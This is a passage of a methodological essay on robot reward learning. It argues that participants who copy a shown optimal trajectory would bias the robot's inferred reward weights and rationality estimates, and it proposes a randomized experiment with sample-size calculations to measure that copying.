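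It is therefore unknown how closely people follow a shown trajectory when asked to pursue an objective. The evidence from robot teaching does not establish whether most participants ignore the trajectory's incidental details or reproduce them. It is also unknown whether the effect would differ between people who guide an arm by hand, use a joystick or push a robot that is already moving.

It is also not yet known whether showing people the trajectory makes the robot's estimate of the weights better or worse. If the robot learned less accurate weights from people who weren't shown the trajectory, this could be because those who saw it copied it, or because those who didn't see it had less information about how the objective balances height against distance.

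## How copying distorts the reward the robot infers

Nobody has measured how strongly people teaching a robot copy the behaviour they were shown, but a small model with invented numbers can illustrate how different amounts of copying would affect the robot's estimate of the reward. The model reduces a demonstration to a single choice, the height h at which a participant carries a cup.

### A pull towards the shown height

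Suppose the participant intends to carry the cup at height g. Without copying, they follow the Boltzmann model with a reward of −½(h − g)², so heights further from g are less likely. (Apart from a constant, this is a weighted sum of two features, the height and its square, and g is the weight on height.) Copying adds a second pull, of strength λ, towards the height s in the shown trajectory:

P(h) ∝ exp(−½β(h − g)² − ½λ(h − s)²).

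Multiplying out the squares and collecting the terms that contain h gives

−½(β + λ)h² + (βg + λs)h,

and completing the square turns this into

−½(β + λ)(h − m)², with m = (βg + λs)/(β + λ).

The leftover terms don't contain h, so they don't affect which heights are more likely. The participant's heights therefore follow a bell curve with mean m, a weighted average of the intended and shown heights. The curve's precision (one divided by its variance) is β + λ.

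The robot's model does not include λ, so given enough demonstrations, it will mistake m for the intended height and β + λ for the participant's precision.

The best height under the assigned objective is 10 cm, so the experimenter shows a trajectory at 10 cm. The participant intends 20 cm, perhaps because they misunderstood the objective or like more clearance. If β = 1 and λ = 3, they will carry the cup at an average height of (20 + 3 × 10)/4 = 12.5 cm. The study reports an error of 2.5 cm relative to the assigned objective, but the robot's estimate is 7.5 cm below the height the participant intended.

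The table shows the same participant with other strengths of copying.

| λ (with β = 1) | Mean height (cm) | Error the study reports (cm) | Distance from the participant's intention (cm) | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.23 | 18.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4 |

The two distances always add up to 10 cm, so every centimetre that copying takes off the reported error moves the robot a centimetre further from what the participant intended. Regret falls even faster than the error, from 50 without copying to about 3 at λ = 3, because it depends on the square of the error.

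The one-fifth response in Forbes and Hamilton's pointing experiment would imply a λ of 0.23. A λ of 3 is far stronger and would probably require deliberate copying.

### Right on average, but too sure

If the participant intends 10 cm, the mean is 10 cm however strongly they copy, so the robot's estimate is correct and doesn't reveal the copying. But the precision is still 4 instead of 1, so the robot infers that the person is four times as precise as they are. Four demonstrations from this participant give as precise an average as sixteen from someone who doesn't copy. A study could therefore report that the robot learns from very few demonstrations, when it would need many more from people who had not seen the optimal behaviour.

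The extra precision also matters if the robot later uses it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* recommends estimating β from calibration data instead of assuming a value. Experimenters give people a known reward function, collect their feedback, and pick the β that makes this feedback most likely. The method assumes that experimenters can "incept" the calibration reward into a person's head, which the paper acknowledges may be difficult.

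Suppose an experimenter calibrated β by showing a participant the optimal trajectory before they demonstrated. In the height model, this would give a β of 4. Later, the same person teaches the robot something new without seeing an example, and their true β is 1. They want the cup carried at 10 cm but carry it at 12 cm, a slip of two standard deviations. With the correct β, this demonstration multiplies the robot's odds that they want 12 cm rather than 10 cm by about 7. With a β of 4, it multiplies those odds by almost 3,000.

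The paper proves more generally that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Its simulations also show that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, so it advises erring on the low side, but copying raises the estimate.

An inflated β could also lead the robot to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In the paper's simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback when people were very precise, but choices between two trajectories were more informative when people were erratic. A robot calibrated on copied demonstrations might keep asking for demonstrations when it would learn more by asking people to choose between trajectories.

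Some robots re-estimate β in each situation to judge how far to trust what the person did. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses this method, in which β should be high when the robot's features explain the person's input well and low when they don't. This is a sensible precaution against a missing feature, but it won't detect that someone is copying an optimal trajectory. The assigned weights explain that trajectory perfectly, which should raise β and make the robot trust the demonstration more.

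But high precision doesn't prove that someone has copied, because they may just have a steady hand. Someone who worked out from the example that 10 cm is the right balance has changed their g, not their λ, and will also average 10 cm. A group can also look imprecise even when most of its members copied. If three in four participants copied exactly and the rest carried the cup at 20 cm, the group would average 12.5 cm with a standard deviation of over 4 cm.

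### A preference that no participant has

In the vase example, the arm can pass equally well on the left or the right. If participants aren't shown a route, about half might go each way. If the experimenter shows the left route and everyone copies it, all the demonstrations go left.

A robot with no feature for the side of the vase will learn nothing from this. A robot with such a feature may learn a preference for the left. Say it starts with an 80 per cent probability that people don't mind which side they take and 10 per cent for each preference, and assumes that someone with a preference follows it nine times in ten. After five demonstrations on the left, the probability of a preference for the left is

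(0.1 × 0.9⁵) / (0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.5⁵ + 0.1 × 0.1⁵) ≈ 0.70.

After ten, it is 98 per cent. If the experimenter had shown the right route, the same people with the same objective would have made the robot just as sure of the opposite preference.

Regret in this scene would be zero, because the left route is as good as the right. The mistake would produce regret only in a scene where the left route is worse, for example because it is longer, and the learned preference is strong enough to make the robot take it anyway. The problem would show up sooner in the error in the weights, because the assigned weight for the side is zero and any learned preference for the left is therefore an error.

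The robot may be even more confident if it considers more routes on one side than on the other. *LESS is More* (2020) points out that the Boltzmann model gives two equally good routes, left and right, a probability of one half each, but that adding two similar routes on the right reduces the probability of going left to a quarter. The robot then treats going left as stronger evidence of a preference for the left. With one route on the left and three on the right, the same five demonstrations would raise the probability of that preference from 70 to 97 per cent. The paper proposes a different model that limits the effect of similar alternatives. This would remove the increase, but the original 70 per cent would remain because it comes from copying.

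The robot wrongly assumes that participants chose between routes. Roboticists call the trajectories a person could have produced their choice set, and *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when the robot assumes the wrong choice set. Some errors are much more harmful than others, and in the most extreme case the robot mistakes what the person did for the worst available option and updates strongly towards the opposite of their true reward.

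A participant who considers only the shown route effectively has a choice set of one. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot that assumes such a set learns nothing from the demonstration, because the only available trajectory is the best one under every reward. They present this as the worst that can happen when a robot underestimates what people can do, but a robot would be right to learn nothing from a participant who only copies.

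### Many rewards behind one path

Even when participants don't copy, the path they demonstrate leaves much of the reward undetermined. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), infinitely many rewards may fit the same behaviour. One is a reward that is the same everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) calculate how much of the reward the robot cannot learn from behaviour. If there are n situations with k possible actions in each, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The robot can at best learn how likely the person is to take each action. Since these probabilities add up to one in every situation, they provide only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknown. Studies that describe the reward with a few features avoid most but not all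 of this ambiguity. In the earlier cup example, a range of weights made the middle trajectory best.

People's mistakes can help narrow that range. If a participant sometimes takes the low trajectory and occasionally the high one, the robot can use the frequencies to infer how much worse each is than the middle one, and work out the ratio from those differences. Someone who repeats the shown trajectory every time gives the robot no such information. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find more generally that, as long as the environment stays the same, the reward is less ambiguous if people follow the Boltzmann model than if they always act optimally.

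*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses a simulated driver to illustrate how imperfect behaviour can reveal more about preferences than optimal behaviour. A driver who plans well ahead does the same thing whether or not they care much about speed, so their behaviour reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, while one who doesn't stays in lane. Copying makes preferences harder to infer, because people with different objectives then behave alike.

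Demonstrations in a second scene should reduce the ambiguity about the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant, as long as the same reward produced the behaviour in both. Copying breaks that condition because the shown trajectory also influences the behaviour.

Suppose a taller box on the table makes 16 cm the best height, and a participant who fully understands the objective intends that height. If the 10 cm trajectory still influences them as strongly as before, their demonstrations will average (16 + 3 × 10)/4 = 11.5 cm. Their height rises by only 1.5 cm, although the best height has risen by 6 cm. The first scene alone left the answer ambiguous, but a robot that compares the two scenes would wrongly conclude that the participant cares much less about clearing the box than they do.

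This would not happen if the experimenter showed a new optimal trajectory in every scene, as Losey and colleagues did before each task. The shown and intended heights would both rise to 16 cm, and so would the average. The robot would then appear to have learned an objective that carries over between scenes, even if the participant had only copied each example.

### How much a wrong model of people costs

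Copying is one of many ways people depart from the Boltzmann model, and theorists disagree about how much such departures matter. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that, when actions are continuous, there is always some pattern of human behaviour that differs very little from the robot's model but leads to a very large error in the inferred reward.

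They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's behaviour would have to be unusual at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which would be a strange coincidence for most biases. Copying comes closer to meeting this condition, because it makes one path more likely, and the robot then sees that path.

The expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average gap between the model and the person's real behaviour, provided that the log-probability of each action curves downwards smoothly as the reward weights change. The height model meets this condition. For the participant who intends 20 cm, the gap (measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is about 1.8 when λ is 0.23 and 28 when λ is 3, and the squared errors are 3.6 and 56. So if motor contagion were the only problem, the harm would be fairly mild, and a guarantee that covers small errors in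 the model would be useful. With strong copying, the gap is too large for the guarantee to provide much reassurance.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They prove that none of the standard models is robust to arbitrarily small changes in the person's behaviour, and they recommend caution in using these methods to find out what people want. They also note that the inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's true intentions if the aim is only to imitate behaviour. If a robot only has to reproduce a good movement, participants' reasons for making it matter little.

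A robot that modelled the copying could correct for it. Its best estimate of the intended height would be m + (λ/β)(m − s), which in the example is 12.5 + 3 × 2.5 = 20 cm. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that such a correction can be very valuable. A robot that treated systematically biased people as merely noisy sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Modelling the right type of bias helped even when the assumed strength was wrong.

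However, the correction magnifies random error. A single demonstration from the copier has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, which the correction multiplies by four to give 2 cm, compared with 1 cm for someone who doesn't copy. Even with a perfect correction, the robot would therefore need four times as many demonstrations from the copier to estimate their intention equally well.

The robot also can't learn the strength of copying from demonstrations in a single scene. An average of 12.5 cm and a precision of 4 fit all three of these participants:

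| β | λ | Intended height (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 |
| 1 | 3 | 20 |

More demonstrations would make the estimates of the average and the precision more certain, but they would not be evidence for any row over the others. The standard model in effect assumes the first row in advance.

### Comparing algorithms on the same people

Many robot-teaching studies aim to show that one algorithm is better than another, not to measure how well a robot infers what people want. If both algorithms receive demonstrations from people who saw the same example, copying affects both, and the comparison may still be fair unless copying helps one algorithm more than the other.

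Suppose the assigned objective makes 10 cm the best height for carrying the cup, but participants who see no example are overcautious and carry it at 14 cm. Algorithm A assumes that people are nearly optimal and takes their average height as the best one. Algorithm B subtracts 4 cm from the average to correct for their caution. Without an example, B infers the correct height and A is 4 cm too high. If an example at 10 cm pulls the average down to 11 cm (again with λ three times β), A is only 1 cm too high but B is 3 cm too low, so A now ranks above B.

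| | Participants' average (cm) | Error of A (cm) | Error of B (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Example at 10 cm | 11 | 1 | 3 |

Algorithm B works better for people who teach without an example, but a researcher relying on the study would choose algorithm A. Showing participants the optimal trajectory makes their demonstrations more like those A is designed for and removes the flaw B is designed to correct.

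Copying may have made the advantage of Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm look smaller than it was. Their algorithm allows for teachers' limitations, while the standard learner in their comparison does not. If their participants had seen the ideal motion and copied it as well as the joystick allowed, this would probably have helped the standard learner, yet their algorithm still did better. However, the joystick limited how much difference an example could make.

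Losey and colleagues' finding that a learning robot outperforms one under impedance control should also hold even if participants were copying. A robot under impedance control returns to its wrong path after every push, however well the participant knows the right one. The size of the advantage is less certain, because participants who remember the right path may push more accurately, and only the learning robot can use an accurate push to improve its later motion.

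Their comparison of two learning rules is harder to judge. A participant who tries to restore a remembered path might correct the cup's height and tilt together. That would suit the rule that updates every weight, since it treats every change as intentional. A participant with a clear picture of the path might instead notice each error and correct them one at a time. The data don't show whether participants made their corrections together or separately.

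Comparisons between kinds of feedback are riskier than comparisons between algorithms, because an example may affect one kind of feedback more than another. Participants can reproduce a shown height almost exactly in a demonstration, but when they choose between two trajectories, neither may match it. Demonstrations could then appear the better way to teach a robot only because they let participants copy the example more closely.

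Claims that the robot has recovered what people want are especially weak when participants have just seen the optimal trajectory. A low error then shows that the algorithm can find the assigned weights from movements close to that trajectory. This is a useful check because it would catch an algorithm that fails even on good input. But a low error doesn't show that participants held the assigned objective, or that the robot could infer an objective from people who hadn't seen the optimal trajectory first.

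### When participants say the robot understood

Because participants' ratings don't depend on the assigned weights, they could in principle reveal a failure that the error and regret miss. Someone who intended 20 cm and watched the robot settle on 12.5 cm could say that it had misunderstood, even though the study recorded a small error.

Losey and colleagues asked participants whether the robot had understood them. The answers would depend on whether participants judged the robot by their own preferences or by the path they had been told to produce, and the question does not make clear which they used.

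That question was one of four on the understanding scale. Another was whether the robot had learned from the participant's corrections. People can judge this without any preference about the cup, by pushing the arm, letting go and seeing whether it stays corrected. The answers were consistent enough for the researchers to combine the questions into a single score. The learning robot's much higher score is good evidence that people noticed which robot responded to them, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference came from feeling that the robot knew what they wanted.

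In the experiment on learning rules, participants thought the robot that updated one weight at a time was better at learning what they meant to correct (p = 0.031) and left them with fewer mistakes to undo (p < 0.01). The robot's record of updates in the wrong direction supports the second rating. However, participants knew which rule the robot was using, which could have influenced their answers. Their ratings of their overall success in teaching the task didn't differ significantly between the rules.

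Participants' ratings are more convincing when they would have had the same objective without seeing an example. Jonnavittula and Losey showed participants what each algorithm had learned from their flawed demonstrations, and participants preferred the new algorithm (p < 0.01). One called it "the only one I would trust". In the coffee task, participants hardly needed to be told that the cup should stay upright, so they could judge the result by their own standard. But they may have only the example to judge by when deciding whether an arm should carry a cup at 10 cm or 14 cm.

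## Study designs that avoid or detect copying

Experimenters can prevent copying by not showing an optimal trajectory, or they can show one and check what participants learned from it. Researchers have tried versions of both, mostly for other reasons. Without an example, participants have to learn the objective in some other way and may misunderstand it.

### Stating the aims in words

Merker and colleagues described the four aims of their coffee task to 12 people in words. Participants then guided a robot arm by hand to whichever of eight positions they thought would teach it best. They saw no ideal path and could choose the end point, so they had little to copy.

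The published instructions list the aims but not how much each one mattered, while the researchers scored the robot against a reward that gave all four features the same weight. A participant who cared twice as much about spilling coffee as about height would have followed the instructions and still lowered the robot's score.

Even a short phrase about one feature can mislead people. In one condition, the robot said it was uncertain about a feature, such as distance to the laptop, and asked for a demonstration that focused on it. Some participants kept the mug as far from the laptop as they could. Others thought the robot wanted to see a safe working distance and moved closer to the laptop than they had in the other conditions, although the experimenters had told everyone to stay away from electronics. Participants' average scores for laptop distance varied more in this condition (standard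 deviation 0.137) than when the robot gave no explanation (0.062). Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour to the words, but this would bring back the risk of copying.

In another condition, participants watched the robot's own flawed attempt before they demonstrated. They then kept slightly closer to the person and the laptop than when they had watched nothing (0.393 against 0.412 for the person and 0.360 against 0.378 for the laptop, where higher means further away). If the robot's path came too close, a weak pull towards it would produce this result. But the differences are tiny, and the instructions also differed between the conditions. One participant's comment is stronger evidence of copying. They liked this condition because they could make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory", which means they were knowingly using the path they had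 watched as a template.

### Paying people to want it

Economists have a similar problem, because they can't observe how much a trader in an experiment values a good. They usually solve it by inducing a value, which means setting it themselves through payments. Smith (1976) set out the theory in *Experimental economics*. If an experimenter promises to pay a buyer £5 for a token, the token is worth £5 to the buyer regardless of their own tastes, and buying it for £3 earns them £2. The method assumes that people prefer more money to less when they give up nothing to get it.

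An experimenter can use payments to convey weights that no single trajectory can. For example, each participant could start with £2 and lose 60p for each unit of height and 80p for each unit of closeness to the laptop. But participants don't know what 0.4 units of height looks like until they have moved the cup and seen the deduction, so they need practice with feedback. The payments also have to be large enough to outweigh the effort of moving a robot arm.

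Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, taught participants a reward this way in a computer game. Sixty people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles, where each colour was either safe or dangerous. They lost two points, worth 4 cents, for stepping on a dangerous tile and earned ten points for finishing a round. After each round with feedback, they played on a new grid without feedback, so they had to apply what they had learned about the colours instead of repeating a path. They did this for all eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours.

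Each reward consisted of only three yes-or-no facts but took two rounds to teach and test. Teaching the balance between a cup's height and its distance from a laptop would take longer. Participants might also settle on the first path that earns a high reward and repeat it, as people repeat their own earlier movements. Practising in several layouts would reduce that risk.

In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, participants only had to reach the right place. They first searched a grid to find the reward for themselves. In each round, they were then told its location in a line of text and chose their own route. This is an easy way to avoid showing an example, but it only works when a few words can fully specify the objective.

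### Teachers who leave the best path on purpose

In both experiments, people also moved differently when they were teaching. Ho and colleagues asked some participants to do the task and others to show it to a partner who didn't know the reward. In the search game, the showing group more often took the route that made their destination obvious early (an average of 1.82 rounds out of 3 for each of two goals, compared with 1.05). In the tile game, they wandered across several safe colours, sometimes going back and forth between them, while participants who were just doing the task took efficient routes. A standard reward-learning algorithm learned more accurately from the wandering.

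A participant given only text instructions who departs from the optimal trajectory may fully understand the objective and be trying to make it clear to the robot. Experimenters can check this by asking participants to perform the task once for themselves after they finish teaching. Showing an optimal trajectory beforehand might also discourage these useful departures, since it presents the efficient path as the right one, but no one appears to have tested this.

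### Letting participants keep their own preferences

Experimenters can avoid assigning an objective. In the *Drink Delivery Experiment*, Stanford's ILIAD robotics lab asked people to train a robot to serve a drink however they preferred. The instructions described five factors: which drink to bring, which way the pan handle should point, whether to pass behind the stove or over it, how high to pass over the pan, and how fast to move. They illustrated the alternatives for each factor without recommending any. Participants then answered 36 questions, most by moving a slider to show how much they preferred one trajectory to another.

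Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), who developed the slider method, define two measures of success in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, but both require the user's true weights. The researchers had no assigned weights to score against for real people, so *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) instead reports how well the learned reward predicted answers that the robot had not used for learning. If the reward gives each of ten such choices a probability of 0.8, their combined probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Guessing between two options would give 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. By this measure, the robot learned more from the slider than from questions that only let people pick one of two trajectories or call them about equal.

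Predicting a person's answers is a fair test of whether the robot has learned something about them, but it can't reveal an influence that affects all of their answers. The lab's instruction page included an example trajectory. If the example made people favour a high path over the pan, they would favour it in both the answers used for learning and those held back for testing, and the robot would score well. Showing each participant a randomly chosen example would let the lab check for this influence.

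People may also not have stable preferences about how a robot carries a drink. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) encouraged participants to be consistent by asking them to rank the features, described in plain language, before answering any questions. In two simulated tasks, 15 participants then compared the trajectories that two methods had produced for them and said which suited them better. They significantly preferred the one from the researchers' method. This judgement doesn't depend on weights chosen by the experimenter, but it only ranks the two methods, so both trajectories could still be poor. The robot also has to plan new trajectories during the session. This would have taken too long with the physical robot, so the researchers left out the comparison there.

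A demonstration can misrepresent a person's preferences even if nobody has influenced it. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A car that learned from their driving would be too aggressive for them, even if the experimenter had not shown them an example.

### The case for showing

Own-preference studies answer a different question from studies with an assigned objective. An experimenter who needs to know the error in the weights has to assign them and then explain them to participants. A verbal description leaves the weights vague, and seeing the numbers doesn't help most people. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people find it hard to work out the best behaviour from a numerical reward, especially one with many features.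 They cite a study suggesting that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

Misunderstanding the objective spoils the data, as copying does. If a participant who only read the objective thinks the cup should travel at 20 cm when the best height is 10 cm, a robot that learns exactly what they intended will be off by 10 cm, and the experimenter will wrongly blame the algorithm. Showing participants the path is a sensible way to address this, and it is safer if the experimenter shows more than one path and tests what participants learned.

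Paths from different scenes convey the weights more precisely. Lee and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that takes two extra steps to avoid some mud. An observer learns that mud is bad, but not how bad. If the robot then goes through mud when avoiding it would take four extra steps, the observer can infer that the penalty for mud is between two and four steps (the true penalty is three).

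The same approach works for the cup. In the original scene, the middle trajectory is best whenever the laptop matters between 1 and 2.5 times as much as height. Suppose the experimenter moves the laptop partly aside, so that closeness falls to 0.6 on the low trajectory, 0.4 on the middle one and 0.3 on the high one. Under the assigned weights, the low trajectory is now best, at −0.54 against −0.56 for the middle one, but it would not be if the laptop mattered more than 1.5 times as much as height. A participant who sees both optimal trajectories can infer that the laptop matters between 1 and 1.5 times as much as height, and can also see that the right height depends on where the laptop is.

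Researchers can show participants two equally good paths in the same scene, such as one on each side of the vase, to make clear that the side doesn't matter. This should reduce copying if the findings from McGuigan and colleagues' puzzle box apply here. But many scenes have only one best path, and participants could take two examples as a request to alternate.

### Asking participants to predict the best path

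Experimenters can test whether participants understood the examples by asking them what the robot should do in a new layout. Lee and colleagues did this with 216 people online. They told participants which features counted in each of three games, but not how much weight each feature had. Participants had to infer the weights from five or seven optimal trajectories, which they could watch as often as they liked. They then drew what they thought was the best path in six new layouts for each game.

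| Difficulty of the layout | Optimal answers |
|---|---|
| Low | 86% |
| Medium | 71% |
| High | 40% |

These participants got most of the hard layouts wrong, even though they had much more help than someone who watches a robot carry a cup once. Choosing examples that contradicted people's likely expectations raised their success on hard layouts from 37 to 44 per cent but lowered it on easy ones from 90 to 83 per cent. People were less confident about the harder layouts, so a confidence rating would help experimenters identify who is guessing.

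A layout is hard here if few of the weights that a participant might still believe in would lead to the right path, a precise definition that is useful for designing other tests. Taking the laptop off the table creates an easy layout, because anyone who prefers a lower cup will choose the low trajectory, whatever they think about laptops. Moving the laptop partly aside creates a harder one. A participant who believes that the laptop matters twice as much as height, which is consistent with the original example, would sincerely choose the middle trajectory again.

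On the hard layout, that participant looks exactly like someone who is copying, but on the easy layout the two behave differently. Experimenters therefore need easy layouts to detect copying and hard ones to find out whether participants know the weights.

Excluding everyone who fails the test can bias a comparison between groups. If more people fail after reading a description than after watching a path, the people left in the text-only group will be unusually good at understanding objectives. It is safer to analyse everyone and separately report the results for those who passed.

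### Having participants demonstrate in a changed scene

Some people can predict the right path in a changed scene but still drift towards the one they were shown when they guide the robot's arm. A changed-scene test measures this drift directly by having participants demonstrate in a layout where the shown trajectory is no longer optimal. The test requires a second layout and a few more minutes per person.

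Robotics researchers more often change the scene for the robot only. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) told 15 people to train a robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its arm low, then tested the robot in different layouts. A robot trained on five demonstrations often made no attempt to reach the goal because it put too much weight on avoiding the block, which stood closer to the robot in one of the test layouts. Participants preferred a robot trained on one demonstration and their answers to 15 questions about their preferences (p = 0.02).

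Testing the robot in new layouts is good practice because it exposes rewards that only work where the robot learned them, but it doesn't show why a reward is wrong. In the study by Palan and colleagues, demonstrations from a single scene were enough to teach the robot a wrong reward without any copying. The paper describes no example path that participants could have copied, and many participants struggled with the keyboard controls.

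### An experiment that would measure copying

The direct test, which shows an optimal trajectory to only half the participants, can miss copying. If most people would have chosen something close to that trajectory anyway, the two groups will look alike even if everyone who saw it copied. Showing different optimal trajectories to different people solves this problem.

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup over a closed laptop, whose lid is 2 cm above the table, and under a shelf at 28 cm. The assigned objective is to keep the cup at least 8 cm from both, and the arm loses one point for each centimetre closer than that. If we ignore the cup's size, every height from 10 to 20 cm is equally good. Routes A and B are identical except that A crosses at 10 cm and B at 20 cm.

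The experimenter gives everyone the same written objective, lets them practise the controls on an unrelated task, and then randomly assigns each person to watch route A, route B or nothing. Each participant gives several demonstrations in the original scene and several in a changed one, where the laptop is 5 cm higher and the shelf 5 cm lower. In the changed scene, only 15 cm is optimal, and both routes lose five points. Half the participants should start with the changed scene, so that the experimenter can separate the influence of the shown route from people's tendency to repeat their own movements.

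If people would choose 14 cm on average in the original scene without an example, the group averages would be as follows, in centimetres.

| Response to the shown route | Original: A | Original: B | Original: text only | Changed: A | Changed: B | Changed: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the objective | 14 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Drift a fifth of the way | 13.2 | 15.2 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
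| Drift three quarters of the way | 11 | 18.5 | 14 | 11.3 | 18.8 | 15 |
| Copy exactly | 10 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 20 | 15 |

The slope of demonstrated height on shown height estimates how much people copy:

slope = (average height in group B − average height in group A) / (20 − 10).

The measure is 0 if the route has no influence and 1 if people reproduce its height exactly. The two heights score equally under the objective in the original scene, so the objective cannot explain a difference between the groups.

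In the earlier model, where copying pulls a participant from their intended height towards the shown one, the slope equals λ/(β + λ). Random assignment gives both groups the same intended height on average, so the intended height cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The slope would also distinguish the three types of participant whose demonstrations looked identical in that model, because groups made up of each type would have slopes of 0, 0.5 and 0.75. The spread of each person's repeated demonstrations gives β + λ. Multiplying that sum by the slope gives λ, and the remainder is β.

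The results from the two scenes have to be read together. A slope near 1 in the original scene and near 0 in the changed one would mean that people copy an example only when doing so doesn't make their demonstration worse. This copying could still teach the robot a false preference for a height, but it would show that participants understood the objective well enough to adapt. A high slope in both scenes would be much more worrying, because it would mean that participants kept copying the example after it had stopped being good.

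The slope doesn't show why people copy. A participant who watched route A may have come to believe that the cup should be at 10 cm. Asking participants afterwards whether the height mattered, and why, would help to identify those who believed this. The wording used to present the route also matters, because participants told to "make the robot do this" would be following an instruction if they copied it. The experimenter could call the route "one good way to do the task", or use the wording common in existing studies if the aim is to find out how much copying affects those studies.

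The researchers should also run the same learning algorithm on each person's demonstrations and compare the rewards it learns. If the robot has a feature for height, groups A and B may teach it opposite preferences. Comparing these groups with the text-only group shows whether the example does more good than harm. If text-only participants misjudge the gap and average 11 cm in the changed scene, they lose about four points, while groups that move a fifth of the way towards the routes they were shown lose only about one. In that case, showing the route improved the data despite the copying.

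### How many people it would take

The number of participants depends on d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

people, plus one or two to correct for small samples. A medium difference, d = 0.5, takes about 64 per group, or 192 for all three groups. The robot-teaching experiments in which people physically moved or corrected an arm mostly had between 9 and 15 participants in total.

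If people's heights vary with a standard deviation of 4 cm, comparing groups A and B would take the following numbers.

| Slope | Difference between A and B (cm) | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 253 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1.0 | 17 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 6 |

A 12-person study split into two groups could therefore reliably detect copying only if people went about three quarters of the way to the shown height. It would usually miss an influence as weak as the one-fifth response in Forbes and Hamilton's pointing experiment.

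Comparing route A with the text-only group would be far less sensitive. At a slope of 0.2, the two groups' averages differ by only 0.8 cm in the original scene, and detecting that would take almost 400 people per group. This is the main reason to use two routes. Moving the routes further apart would also help, but doubling the gap may not double the effect, because Forbes and Hamilton's participants responded less and less as the movement became more extreme.

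A study can also reduce the number of participants it needs by recording a demonstration from each person before they see a route, and adjusting for it in the analysis. If the cup heights in people's demonstrations before and after seeing the route correlate at 0.7, this would roughly halve the number needed, to about 33 per group. But people who have already moved the cup their own way may stick to it, which would make copying look weaker than in a study where they see the route first.

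At 45 minutes each, 192 participants would take 144 hours of robot time. Running the experiment online with a simulated arm and keyboard controls would make it practical, and Lee et al. and Shaheen et al. each recruited more than 200 people online. This version would measure deliberate copying well enough, since people can aim for a remembered height with any device. Testing whether people drift towards a path when they hold the arm themselves would require a laboratory study.
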